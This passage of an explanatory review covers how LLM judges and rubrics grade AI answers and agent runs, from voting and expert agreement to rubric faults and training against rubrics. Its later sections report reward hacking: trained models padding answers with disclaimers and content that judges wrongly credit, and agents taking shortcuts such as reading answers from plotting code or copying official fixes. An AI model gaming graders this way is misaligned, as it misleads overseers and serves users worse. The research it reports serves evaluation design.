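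| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Assistant replies | −4.5 points |

Only the two gains on essays remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Both judges had marked essays far lower than people did, and they marked less harshly when given the whole rubric.

The two methods had similar accuracy but didn't always produce the same verdicts. Luna's verdicts differed between methods in 24.3% of cases, DeepSeek's in 22.6% and Gemini's in 11.6%. Much of this was ordinary inconsistency. When the researchers repeated identical whole-rubric calls on a tenth of the texts, 13.8%, 12.1% and 7.4% of the judges' verdicts still changed. A developer comparing two methods should therefore run one of them twice, to avoid mistaking the judge's normal variation for an effect of the method.

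Using one call per rubric also saved less money than expected. It cut the number of calls by a factor of 4.9, but costs fell by only 45% for Luna, 44% for Gemini and 19% for DeepSeek. Most of the cost comes from the text the judge writes, and the judge has to reason about and explain each criterion either way. The saving could be greater for agent runs, where the judge reads much longer text, but that is also where RuVerBench found the largest losses.

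### Why repeated votes stop helping

Another common technique is to ask the same judge several times and take the majority verdict. Whether this helps depends on how likely the judge is to be right about that particular criterion. If each verdict has an independent chance *p* of being right, the chance that a majority of *k* verdicts is right is the sum of

C(k, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k − j)

over every *j* that forms a majority. C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose which *j* of the *k* verdicts are right. For three votes and p = 0.8, this gives 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.896.

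| Chance that one verdict is right | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 94% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 30% | 22% | 16% | 10% |

Voting over repeated judgements makes the judge's usual answer more likely to be the final one. This corrects occasional slips if the usual answer is right, but if the judge consistently misreads the criterion, the few correct answers are outvoted.

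Peng and colleagues found both effects. With five votes, DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 4.3 points on coding runs and Kimi K2.6 gained 3.0. Gains on reports never exceeded 1.2 points. Most of the improvement came within the first three to five votes. On the coding runs, GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 points with three votes but lost 3.6 with nine.

To explain this, the team divided the coding criteria by how often GPT-OSS-120B was right in nine attempts. It was usually right on 80.2% of them and usually wrong on 19.8%. On the criteria it usually got wrong, a single vote was right 10.5% of the time, three votes 6.5% and five votes 4.4%. Nine votes were right 0% of the time, but this was guaranteed because the team used the same nine attempts to define the group.

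The experiment may overstate the benefit of voting in normal use, because the team set the judges to give more varied answers than they might otherwise. Some judges hardly vary, such as LifeSearch's, which gave the same verdict all three times on 98.8% of the criteria, so voting could change very little. It makes sense to measure this variation before paying for extra votes.

### How often do experts agree?

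A judge can't be expected to match human verdicts perfectly if people don't agree among themselves. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) measured how much people agree when judging answers to difficult professional questions. Scale AI's benchmark has 1,100 questions in law and finance, with 19,356 criteria written by 182 professionals. It tests single answers from chatbots, not agent runs.

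Two experts and three judges independently graded the same GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers to 101 questions. Each judge's figures are its average agreement with the two experts.

| Grader | Kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Second expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |

The best judge agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, scoring slightly higher on kappa and slightly lower on macro F1. Experts sometimes disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion, even though independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid.

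A judge can agree with the experts more often than they agree with each other, so judges that match the experts' kappa of 0.589 still have room to improve. Suppose two experts agree on 80 of 100 criteria. On each of the other 20, a judge must agree with exactly one of them, so it agrees with each expert on 10 of the 20 on average. A judge that matched all 80 shared verdicts would therefore agree with the experts 90% of the time on average. A judge that agreed with them only 80% of the time, as often as they agree with each other, would have got 10 of the 80 shared verdicts wrong, or one in eight.

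Researchers could check this directly by reporting the judge's accuracy on the criteria where both experts agree. They could also settle the disputes first, as Peng and colleagues did.

PRBench's kappa is also much lower than RuVerBench's 0.808. Legal and financial questions require more interpretation, and Peng and colleagues had removed unclear criteria and trained their annotators for RuVerBench. Judges will probably be less accurate than they were on RuVerBench when a developer's rubric hasn't been cleaned in this way.

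### Criteria that divide judges

Developers often have no human labels for a new rubric, but they can see where two judges disagree. Rao and Callison-Burch tested *Autorubric*, their free software for grading with rubrics, by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash grade reports by three research agents on 65 questions about AI research. Each judge checked 931 criteria for each agent, giving 2,793 verdicts per judge.

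The judges agreed on 78.5% of the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria that required critical analysis, but on 14% to 15% of those that required a list of items or a certain depth. These rates are approximate because the researchers sorted the criteria by keywords, and one criterion could belong to several types. The pattern fits RuVerBench's finding that judges have more trouble with logic than with format.

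These disagreements changed the scores considerably. Gemini gave OpenAI's agent 0.771, while Claude gave it 0.620. Their scores for Grok's agent were much closer, at 0.618 and 0.579 respectively. Both judges ranked the three agents in the same order, but the gap between OpenAI's and Grok's agents was 0.153 with Gemini as judge and 0.041 with Claude. Without human labels, these results can't show which judge was right.

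A test on students' chemistry answers did have human labels, and on one criterion the judge did worse than chance. The rubric had separate criteria for fully and partially explaining a relationship between two kinds of energy. On the "partially explains" criterion, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the teaching assistants on only 5 of 32 answers (kappa −0.385). Rao and Callison-Burch say the judge gave credit for partial explanations where the human graders had not.

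The graders probably treated the two criteria as alternatives, since a full explanation was worth about two points and a partial one about one. But an answer that fully explains something also partially explains it, so a judge that reads each criterion separately could reasonably mark both as met. If that happened, changing the wording to "explains the relationship only partially" would have prevented most of the errors, while adding more votes would not.

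### Revising the instructions until judge and humans agree

People find such problems only by comparing the judge's verdicts with human ones and examining the differences. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) made this comparison part of building a rubric. Their benchmark, which appeared in November, has 129 coding tasks based on real users' requests. It scores each piece of software 0, 1 or 2 on 11 qualities, such as whether it runs and whether it does what the user asked.

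The team settled the human standard before adjusting the judge:

1. Experts chose the 11 qualities and their weights, and drafted a description of what earns 0, 1 or 2 points on each.
2. Two annotators independently scored the same software and gave reasons. The team revised the descriptions until annotators agreed well.
3. A third annotator read both sets of scores and reasons, examined the software and decided the final scores.
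4. The judge graded the software using the same descriptions as the people. Its scores did not match theirs closely enough.
5. Over several rounds, the team rewrote the judge's instructions to say what evidence it needed and where the line between two scores lay. The qualities, the weights and the human scores stayed the same.

The order matters because changing the human scores and the judge's instructions together could have raised agreement by leading people to adopt the judge's interpretation. The fixed scores also make it possible to tell which meaning people intended, which Han and Kim had no way to do when they rewrote unclear clauses without human labels.

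Step 4 shows that instructions clear enough for people may not be clear enough for a judge. Annotators can ask questions and learn from discussing earlier cases, but the judge has only the written instructions, so the team has to add what the annotators learned.

After these revisions, the judge agreed with the human scores in 93.0% of cases on whether the software was usable, compared with 92.9% for the human annotators. "Usable" means any score above 0, so this measure ignores the difference between 1 and 2. It can also be high just because zeros are rare. On exact scores, the judge matched or exceeded the annotators for some qualities, such as the software's architecture, but Shi and colleagues say its overall agreement with people still needs to improve.

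Repeated revision can also fit the instructions too closely to particular cases. A rule that corrects the judge's mistake on one program may cause a new mistake on another. To detect this, a team can set aside some labelled software and use it only for the final check.

A cheaper option is to show the judge a few graded examples. In the chemistry test, five examples per criterion raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7% on 819 verdicts. The judge corrected 54 verdicts but got 32 wrong that it had previously got right, so even a change that improves overall accuracy needs to be checked on each criterion.

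## Claw-Eval and RubricCraft: finding faults in the rubric itself

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still give a run the wrong score if the rubric is faulty. Suppose the office manager had forgotten to include the criterion about Saturday deliveries in the rubric for the courier memo. The other four verdicts would still be right, but the memo would score 5 ÷ 7, or 0.71, instead of 0.5. The rubric has to be tested separately, because comparing the judge with human annotators can't reveal this mistake when both apply the same incomplete list.

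### Claw-Eval's audit

The simplest way to find faults in a rubric is to have people read it. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Claw-Eval* for a benchmark of 300 agent tasks with 2,159 criteria, about seven per task. The tasks include working with email, calendars and other office services, analysing videos and documents, and advising a simulated client. A program checks some criteria and a judge decides the rest.

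Two senior PhD students in computer science audited the rubrics of 180 tasks graded at least partly by a judge. They read each task, its full rubric and the evidence available to the grader, including trajectories, service logs and finished files. Each student answered three questions, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

| Question | Office services (100 tasks) | Video, documents and code (50) | Dialogues (30) | All 180 |
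|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the rubric fit the ability the task should measure? | 95.0% | 92.0% | 96.7% | 94.4% |
| Does it cover the main conditions for success? | 98.0% | 92.0% | 96.7% | 96.1% |
| Does it rest on evidence the grader has? | 98.0% | 94.0% | 100% | 97.2% |

The overall figures imply 10, 7 and 5 failures. One rubric could fail on more than one question, so between 10 and 22 of the 180 rubrics had a fault. Ye and colleagues describe the faults only in general terms. Typically, a faulty criterion didn't say where partial credit began and ended, or how much of the work it covered.

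These rates describe faults that an earlier review had missed. Before release, a second author checked every task, and the team tried each one on several models and revised or removed the tasks that failed. The auditors' background also matters, because the dialogues cover subjects such as clinical pharmacy, labour law and earthquake-resistant design. A computer scientist can tell whether a rubric matches the request, but may not notice that it omits something a pharmacist would consider essential.

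A judge may be the wrong way to check a criterion even when it has the evidence. In Claw-Eval, an agent scores zero if a program finds that it took a forbidden action, such as emailing someone the task never authorised. The team also gave a judge the full record of tool calls and the grading code, but it missed 12 of the 27 violations the program found. Two people reviewed those 12 without knowing which method had flagged each case, and the final human verdict supported the program every time. Giving the judge the services' logs as well didn't help. Because the rules were clear and the judge had the evidence, rewriting the criteria would probably have achieved less than checking them with code.

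### Faults that a reader can spot

Peng and colleagues carried out a similar review before building RuVerBench, but they examined single criteria instead of whole rubrics. They audited 300 criteria from the source benchmarks and used what they learned to set rules for removing bad ones. They removed about 6% of the source criteria, which were of four kinds:

- criteria that asked for a subjective preference
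- criteria that depended on missing outside information
- criteria that combined several independent conditions
- criteria that nobody could decide from the available evidence

For example, one requirement asked for the "most up-to-date" information without specifying a source or a date, so the same report could meet it one day and fail it a few days later.

A 6% fault rate is fairly high for source criteria that people had already checked. If the faults were spread evenly, a rubric with 25 criteria would contain one or two. The filter also missed some faults. One criterion that stayed in RuVerBench set three conditions at once by requiring a table row to give a study's title, a statistical test and a finding.

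A more detailed list of faults comes from the company Snorkel AI. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, collected 255 expert reviews of 85 rubrics from five sources, including ResearchRubrics. In the first of four rounds, three experts criticised each rubric without any list of faults to guide them. A model proposed ways to group their comments, and the experts revised the groups until new rubrics stopped revealing new kinds of fault. Here are the nine faults they arrived at, with invented examples from the courier task:

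| Fault | Example in a rubric for the courier task |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | "The memo is professional", with no explanation |
| Ungrounded verification | "The monthly totals are correct", without the right totals |
| Several requirements in one | "The memo recommends a courier, states the saving and fits on one page" |
| Missing criterion | Nothing in the rubric covers the spreadsheet |
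| Rigid requirement | "The spreadsheet lists the months from left to right" |
| Redundant criteria | "The memo recommends a courier" and "The memo says which courier to use" |
| Hackable criterion | "The memo lists at least ten advantages" |
| Misaligned criterion | "The memo includes a draft contract with the rival" |
| Miscalibrated weights | Eight points for fitting on one page and one for the recommendation |

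The first three faults make graders disagree. With the other six, graders may agree on a score that measures the wrong thing. The rules for telling the faults apart are useful because each fault needs a different repair. For instance, the criterion "The monthly totals are correct" is already clear, so the writer has to fix it by supplying the totals rather than rewording it.

Aich and colleagues then tested whether software could identify the faults. They introduced eight kinds of fault into 60 expert-written rubrics from GDPval and Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work at a computer's command line. A simple statistical classifier identified the kind of fault in 75.0% of cases, using 17 measurements such as the number of criteria and how relevant they seemed. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the rubrics and named the fault, was right 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the unaltered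 rubrics as sound.

The comparison favours the classifier because its measurements recorded how each damaged rubric differed from the undamaged version, while the model saw only one version. Somebody with a new rubric wouldn't have an undamaged version to compare it with. The damage was also severe, affecting about half of the criteria in each damaged rubric. The low score on undamaged rubrics is still a good reason not to let a model edit a rubric without review, because it may "repair" criteria that were fine.

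The ninth fault, bad weighting, needed a different test. For each task, GPT-5.5 invented five experts with different specialities, and the model voted in each role on whether each criterion was essential. The votes give a *content validity ratio*, a measure from educational testing:

ratio = (essential votes − half the panel) ÷ (half the panel)

Four votes out of five give (4 − 2.5) ÷ 2.5 = 0.6, and no votes give −1. Aich and colleagues compared the ranking of each rubric's criteria by this ratio with their ranking by weight. This was possible for only 48 rubrics, because the panel gave every criterion the same ratio in the other 12. In 10 of the 48, criteria that the panel considered less essential tended to carry more weight.

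The paper's summary attributes these votes to "an expert panel", but no human expert took part. A model and the human writers disagreed about what mattered, and the writers may have been right. Five votes also allow only six possible ratios, so a slightly negative correlation could easily be chance. The result is a good reason to have a second human expert check the weights of those 10 rubrics, but it doesn't show that they were wrong.

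### Comparing several attempts at one task

Some faults in a rubric are hard to find by reading it. In *RubricCraft*, a Microsoft paper from October 2026, Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues look for them by comparing several attempts at the same task. They borrow the idea from software testing, where engineers run independent programs on the same input and investigate any difference in the output.

Their invented example begins with a small sales workbook and a request: add a Total column to the Q3 sheet and leave the other sheets unchanged. The rubric has three criteria, which look complete. Three agents attempt the task:

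| Criterion | Attempt 1: live formulas | Attempt 2: pasted numbers | Attempt 3: live formulas, but restyles a heading on another sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Q3 sheet has a column labelled Total | met | met | met |
| Each total equals the sum of that row's months | met | met | met |
| No other sheet is modified | met | met | depends on the judge |

Attempts 1 and 2 both get full marks, although only the first workbook's totals will update if someone later corrects a monthly figure. No criterion covers this difference. The third attempt shows another problem, since it is unclear from the rubric whether restyling a heading counts as a modification.

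Hasanbeig and colleagues define four faults by the patterns they leave in a table like this one:

- **Unfair:** attempts that do what the request asked still fail the criterion.
- **Incomplete:** attempts differ in a way that matters, but no criterion records the difference.
- **Non-discriminating:** every attempt gets the same verdict.
- **Uncheckable:** the judge can't base its verdict on evidence, so the verdict changes when the judge grades again.

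The first two criteria in the example don't distinguish between the attempts. That alone is not a reason to delete them, because a later agent might add up the wrong months. Hasanbeig and colleagues accept this and say a writer should check such a criterion against the task before removing it. In their illustration, the repair merges the two criteria. An agent that calculates every total correctly but labels the column "Sum" would then fail the whole merged criterion, so the repair would have introduced a new fault by Aich and colleagues' definition.

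The rubric can be fixed by adding a criterion that requires live formulas. If all criteria have equal weight, the second attempt's score then falls from 3/3 to 3/4. But comparing the attempts doesn't show whether the difference between them matters. The request never mentioned formulas. Hasanbeig and colleagues think the user would clearly want them, and BankerToolBench's bankers would agree, but someone who only needs to print the sheet might not care. A person who knows what the work is for still has to decide which differences deserve a criterion.

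The software assigns the work to four roles. Solvers attempt the task, a grader gives each verdict with its evidence, an analyser looks for the four faults, and a fixer edits the faulty criteria. The cycle repeats until the rubric passes or the budget runs out. The attempts must vary in quality, because uniformly good ones would get nearly the same verdict on every criterion.

### The spreadsheet case study

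The team tested the method on 259 tasks from SpreadsheetBench v2, whose grading program compares an agent's workbook with a reference workbook cell by cell. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 each attempted every task. A GPT-5.6 Sol judge then graded the results twice, once with RubricCraft's rubrics and once with simpler ones the same model had written from the task and the starting workbook.

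The team called an output wrong if fewer than 80% of the cells that should have changed matched the reference, and nearly complete if at least 95% did.

| Error | RubricCraft | Simple rubric | Cell-by-cell program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a wrong output (312 outputs) | 29.5% | 42.6% | 0% by definition |
| Fails an output that the program accepts (190) | 0% | 2.6% | 0% by definition |
| Fails a nearly complete output (331) | 2.4% | 6.6% | 42.6% |

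One case shows why the program failed so many good outputs. An agent was asked to audit a model of a company buyout and replace typed-in numbers with formulas. It replaced an interest rate of 0.053 with a link to a cell that adds 0.018 and 0.035, which gives the same value. The program counted the cell as an error because the reference workbook contained the typed number. The output got full marks under RubricCraft's rubric, which accepted equivalent links.

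The rubrics in the table did better than the simple rubrics because their writer had better instructions and had seen how the reference workbook differed from the starting one, which the writer of the simple rubrics had not. Comparing attempts played no part, since the rubrics in the table used only one attempt per task. Repairing the rubrics made little difference on Astra's outputs. When the team graded those outputs three more times with the unrepaired first drafts, 32.7% of the wrong ones passed, compared with 32.1% under the repaired rubrics.

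The team tested the paper's main idea separately by repairing the first drafts with attempts from all three models. This changed 29 rubrics, including 20 that the single-attempt method had accepted, so varied attempts did lead to different repairs. AI reviewers examined 19 of those 20 repairs and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 harmful and 4 neutral. They also found that the reference workbook was wrong in 11 of the 19 tasks, so it makes sense to check an answer key when three different models all disagree with it.

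But three models can also share a mistake, and at least one of the harmful repairs made the rubric accept an error that all three had made. Measured against the reference workbooks, this version was worse overall and passed 40.6% of the Astra outputs that were wrong by that measure. Some of those outputs were probably right and the reference wrong, but human experts would have to check them to find out how many. Hasanbeig and colleagues treat these repairs as evidence that the mechanism works, not as proof of better grading, partly because they built and tested the repairs on the same outputs.

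The study covers only spreadsheets, and models wrote all the rubrics in the comparison, so rubrics written by people may have different faults. A team could still use the method without the software by collecting a few varied attempts, listing the differences between them, and checking that each important difference affects the score.

The team also found that a fault in the evidence can look like a fault in the rubric. The agents' workbooks contained formulas without calculated values, and the judge gave full marks to a bond model that recorded an entire final payment of $15,900 as interest. After Excel recalculated the file, the judge used the same rubric to give it 2.7 out of 4 and identified the error. Recalculation also roughly halved the share of verdicts that changed when the judge graded again with RubricCraft's rubrics.

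### Submissions whose quality is already known

Another way to test a rubric is to grade work whose quality the tester already knows. These *control submissions* need no new agent runs, and most take only minutes to prepare. *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a paper on building tests for coding agents, reports control results for 142 tasks. Its grader always passed the code change that the project had adopted. It never passed a change that only added a comment, a change meant for another task, or filler of the same length as the real solution. It passed submissions with only half of the files in the real change between 8% and 28% of the time.

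A set of controls for the courier rubric might look like this:

| Control submission | Expected score | What a surprising score would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's own spreadsheet and memo | 1 | A criterion that good work can't meet |
| Equally good work with a different layout | 1 | A rigid criterion |
| The manager's work without the Saturday point | 0.7 | A missing criterion or a wrong weight |
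| An empty spreadsheet and an empty memo | 0 | A criterion that requires no work |
| A fluent memo about another firm's couriers | about 0 | Criteria too general for this task |

The courier rubric fails the fourth test. An empty memo fits on one page, so it earns 1 point out of 10. The manager could fix this by requiring the memo to make a recommendation and fit on one page, although that combines two requirements. Alternatively, the manager could keep the two criteria separate and give the length point only if the memo meets the recommendation criterion.

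Controls work best when they are close to the boundary between good and bad. Almost any rubric can reject an empty file, but a good report with one essential fact removed is a harder test. The tester should also grade each control several times, because a single correct result could be luck. In a related set of benchmarks, *Benchmark Factory* found that up to one verdict in six changed when the same grading was repeated.

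The first control also shows whether anyone can complete the task. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) traced 4.7% of recorded failures to broken tasks, including some that sent agents to dead search engines or pages that block automated visitors. It recommends replaying a sample of tasks before release, and Mercor's experts did something similar for APEX-Agents.

### When experts' own work scores 74

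The manager's memo should get full marks because the manager wrote both the memo and the rubric. Professional work by someone who did not write the rubric is a more demanding control. *FinProBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud, 2026) used the same rubrics to score published documents by finance professionals and documents by three AI agents. It covered 20 tasks, each from a different occupation. Four judge models graded every document three times.

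| Author | Tasks with the highest score | Average score out of 100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance professionals | 8 | 73.7 | 68.5 to 78.9 |
| Codex | 3 | 70.3 | 64.4 to 76.2 |
| Qoder | 2 | 70.2 | 65.6 to 74.7 |
| Claude Code | 7 | 69.6 | 62.7 to 76.6 |

A model wrote the rubrics after reading real documents from each occupation. Wang and colleagues made two versions. The first drew on the same document that represented the professional in the comparison, so that document was almost certain to win. They used this version only as an internal check. The scores in the table come from the second version, which drew on different documents of the same type.

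Professionals scored 74 out of 100 on a rubric based on professional work, and the way Wang and colleagues built the rubric makes such a score likely. They kept a standard if it appeared in at least 60% of the documents they analysed for an occupation. If the standards they kept appeared in 75% of documents on average, a typical document would meet about 75% of them. A score of 74 may therefore mean that the document is typical. To score 100, a document would have to include everything that at least 60% of its peers include, which few readers would want.

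Other explanations are possible. The documents came from public sources, so they were presumably written for clients, not in response to the prompt that the agents received. The judges may have been too strict with everyone, and some of the documents may have had weaknesses. The average can't separate these causes. Practitioners would have to review each criterion that a human document failed and decide whether the document or the criterion was at fault. No practitioners checked the criteria or the verdicts.

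The small gap between professionals and agents is just as hard to interpret. The agents may be nearly as good at these tasks, or the rubrics may reward features that agents imitate easily, such as standard sections and risk warnings, and miss what makes a document useful to a client. With 20 tasks, the gap could also be due to chance. The intervals overlap, but that is a weak test because all four authors did the same tasks. An interval for the per-task difference would be more informative.

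Reading real documents did help find missing criteria in one setting. Wang and colleagues extracted professional standards from documents they had set aside, then checked how many of them each rubric covered. For 30 occupations with familiar kinds of document, such as research reports, rubrics based on real documents covered 90.7% of the standards, and rubrics based on the task prompt alone covered 89.2%. For 27 occupations with specialised formats, the figures were 99.1% and 78.0%. The test favours rubrics based on documents, because the standards came from documents of the same type. Even so, the larger gap for specialised formats suggests that rubric writers should look at real examples first when the work follows conventions that outsiders rarely see.

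### Searching transcripts for flaws

All these checks can take place before a benchmark's release. Once agents have run, their trajectories provide more evidence, but there may be far too much for people to read. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether language models could search the trajectories for four flaws: answers that the agent could find without doing the work, broken tools, answers that were easy to guess, and unclear instructions about the form of the answer.

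The scanners found all four in CORE-Bench, where strict number matching had lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score. One task required the agent to run three programs and read the labels on the graph they produced. GPT-5.4 found the labels in the plotting code and answered without running the programs. In another task, the agent had to name the colour of a line, and "light blue" was marked wrong because the expected answer was "blue". In SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, some agents found the official fix in the project's history.

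These benchmarks mostly grade with programs, but rubrics can have the same flaws. A criterion that checks only for the right label has the loophole from the first example, and one that accepts only "blue" is too rigid. A rubric writer who sees an agent use the loophole can add a criterion requiring the agent to run the programs.

Human reviewers checked 742 transcripts from the final test, and their agreement with the scanners varied widely. GPT-5.4 reached an F1 of 0.74 for guessable answers, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached only 0.14 for broken tools. Failed commands are common in normal work, and the scanner often couldn't determine whether the benchmark's designers had intended the difficulty. The scanners also flagged nearly every run on a hacking test for access to hidden information, although the task was to find it. People therefore have to check what the scanners flag. The reviewers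 could see the scanners' output while grading, which may have inflated the agreement.

Mohl and colleagues also calculated how many transcripts someone must read before concluding that a flaw is rare. Suppose the flaw occurs in 5% of runs and a reader notices it 80% of the time. Each transcript then has a 0.05 × 0.8 = 4% chance of revealing it, and the chance of finding nothing in *n* transcripts is 0.96^n, which falls below 5% at about 75 transcripts. A scanner that detects only half the cases needs about 120.

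A rubric can still be faulty even if a search of the transcripts finds no problems. A scanner checks only the transcript, and Mohl and colleagues say it can't find faults in the scoring itself. If the courier rubric left out Saturday deliveries, for example, all the scores could be wrong even though the transcripts looked normal.

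## Training against a rubric: when the score and the overall verdict part

A developer can use a rubric to train a model as well as to grade it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) proposed this for tasks where no program can check the answer, and it is now a standard method. The model writes several answers to the same request, and a judge scores each one against the request's rubric. The training software uses these scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, making the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above the group's average.

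Flaws in a rubric do much more harm in training than in measurement. Suppose a judge credits the courier memo's Saturday criterion whenever the word "Saturday" appears, and one memo in sixteen uses the word without making the required point. This mistake would hardly change the average score in a benchmark, but in training that memo scores higher than otherwise equal memos that lack the word, so the model learns to write more like it. Eventually, most of its memos may contain the word and miss the point. A missing criterion causes a similar problem, because training gives the model no reason to keep a quality that the rubric doesn't score.

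### A judge that credits unmet criteria

*Reward hacking* means raising a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, Scale AI, May 2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen with rubrics. The judge may credit criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important.

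The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions with machine-written rubrics. The judge during training was either GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap, or GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers with the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training. On the original model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in each field.

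With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the panel's score for the medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.36, while the score from GPT-4o-mini rose until almost the end of training. Every 25 steps, the team calculated the share of weight that all three panel members rejected among the criteria the training judge had just begun to credit. With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

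These figures cover only new credits, so 65% doesn't mean that most of the total score was false. As real improvements run out, mistakes will also make up a larger share of the new credits, even if the model finds no new tricks. But the answers from the model trained with GPT-4o-mini did eventually get worse on HealthBench, whose physician-written rubrics weren't used in training. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then fell to 0.277. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and kept nearly all of its gain.

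Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to describe why judges made 53,447 mistakes. Judges accepted part of a requirement as the whole (36.0%), treated an unstated claim as stated (34.6%), or accepted a related idea in place of the exact one (29.4%). GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. Rubric writers can prevent some cases of judges accepting part of a requirement by splitting compound criteria, as LifeSearch's rules require.

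The team also let the untrained model see the medical rubrics while it answered, and the panel gave it 0.75. That was about twice the best score of any version trained with GPT-4o-mini that answered without them. The model could evidently write most of the required content already, so much of what it learned in training was probably which content rubrics tend to ask for. This suggested a way to decide when to stop training without paying for a panel. The team measured how likely the model was, without the rubric, to produce the answers it wrote with the rubric in view. That likelihood peaked at about the same time as the panel's score, so a developer could track it instead.

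### A rubric that leaves out what matters

A better judge did not solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers to 500 medical questions with those of the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B. When the panel graded with the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. When the same three models judged without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

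| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The likely cause is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things. *Presence criteria*, such as "Lists at least three symptoms", require something to appear in the answer, and they carried 90.2% of the weight. *Absence criteria*, which require the answer to avoid errors or unwanted material, carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any answer in one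 sentence.

Answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. For a given question, versions that met more presence criteria contained more false claims, but not a larger share of false claims. The longer answers seem to have had more errors mainly because they made more claims. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain but can't foresee every way it might ramble or mislead, so a rubric can easily end up with more criteria for what to include than for what to avoid.

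The 78.4% majority might have been smaller if the judges had been given neutral instructions. Even without the rubrics, they were told to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Those instructions penalise exactly what the training encouraged. The comparison also had no human judges, and the team ran each training set-up only once.

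The conflict was also milder when the panel used HealthBench's rubrics, in which absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. On those questions, the verdicts with and without a rubric agreed 58.5% of the time, compared with 27.8% for the machine-written rubrics, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24. A more balanced rubric may therefore agree better with an overall verdict. But the team used the physicians' rubrics only for grading, so the study doesn't show how well human-written rubrics work as a reward.

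### What carries over to agent runs

Mahmoud and colleagues studied answers of at most 2,000 tokens, written by a model without tools. The same pressure to add content probably applies to agents that write reports. The hedged answers on APEX-Agents exploited a similar weakness.

Extra actions can do more harm than extra sentences. Suppose a criterion requires an agent to tell a customer about a delay. An agent that writes to every customer on the list also meets the criterion, and it loses no points unless another criterion or a program checks for unnecessary messages.

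False credits may also be more common with agents. Training needs a huge number of verdicts, so developers have a strong reason to use a small, cheap model as the judge. On RuVerBench, small models were much less accurate on coding runs than on reports.

Several research teams already train agents against rubrics. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* lists methods including DR Tulu, which trains research agents with criteria that change during training. Changing the criteria should shorten the time an agent can gain reward from a loophole. Researchers could repeat both comparisons on agent runs, with people giving the overall verdict, to find out whether agents' scores and overall quality diverge in the same way.

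### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. To prevent this, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of each rubric's criteria at each step, always keeping at least three. All answers to the same request are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

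They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, graded answers to separate test questions. With the full rubric, the largest model's medical score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. The table gives Claude's average scores late in training, between steps 400 and 600:

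| Model size (parameters) | Medicine, full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Science, full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

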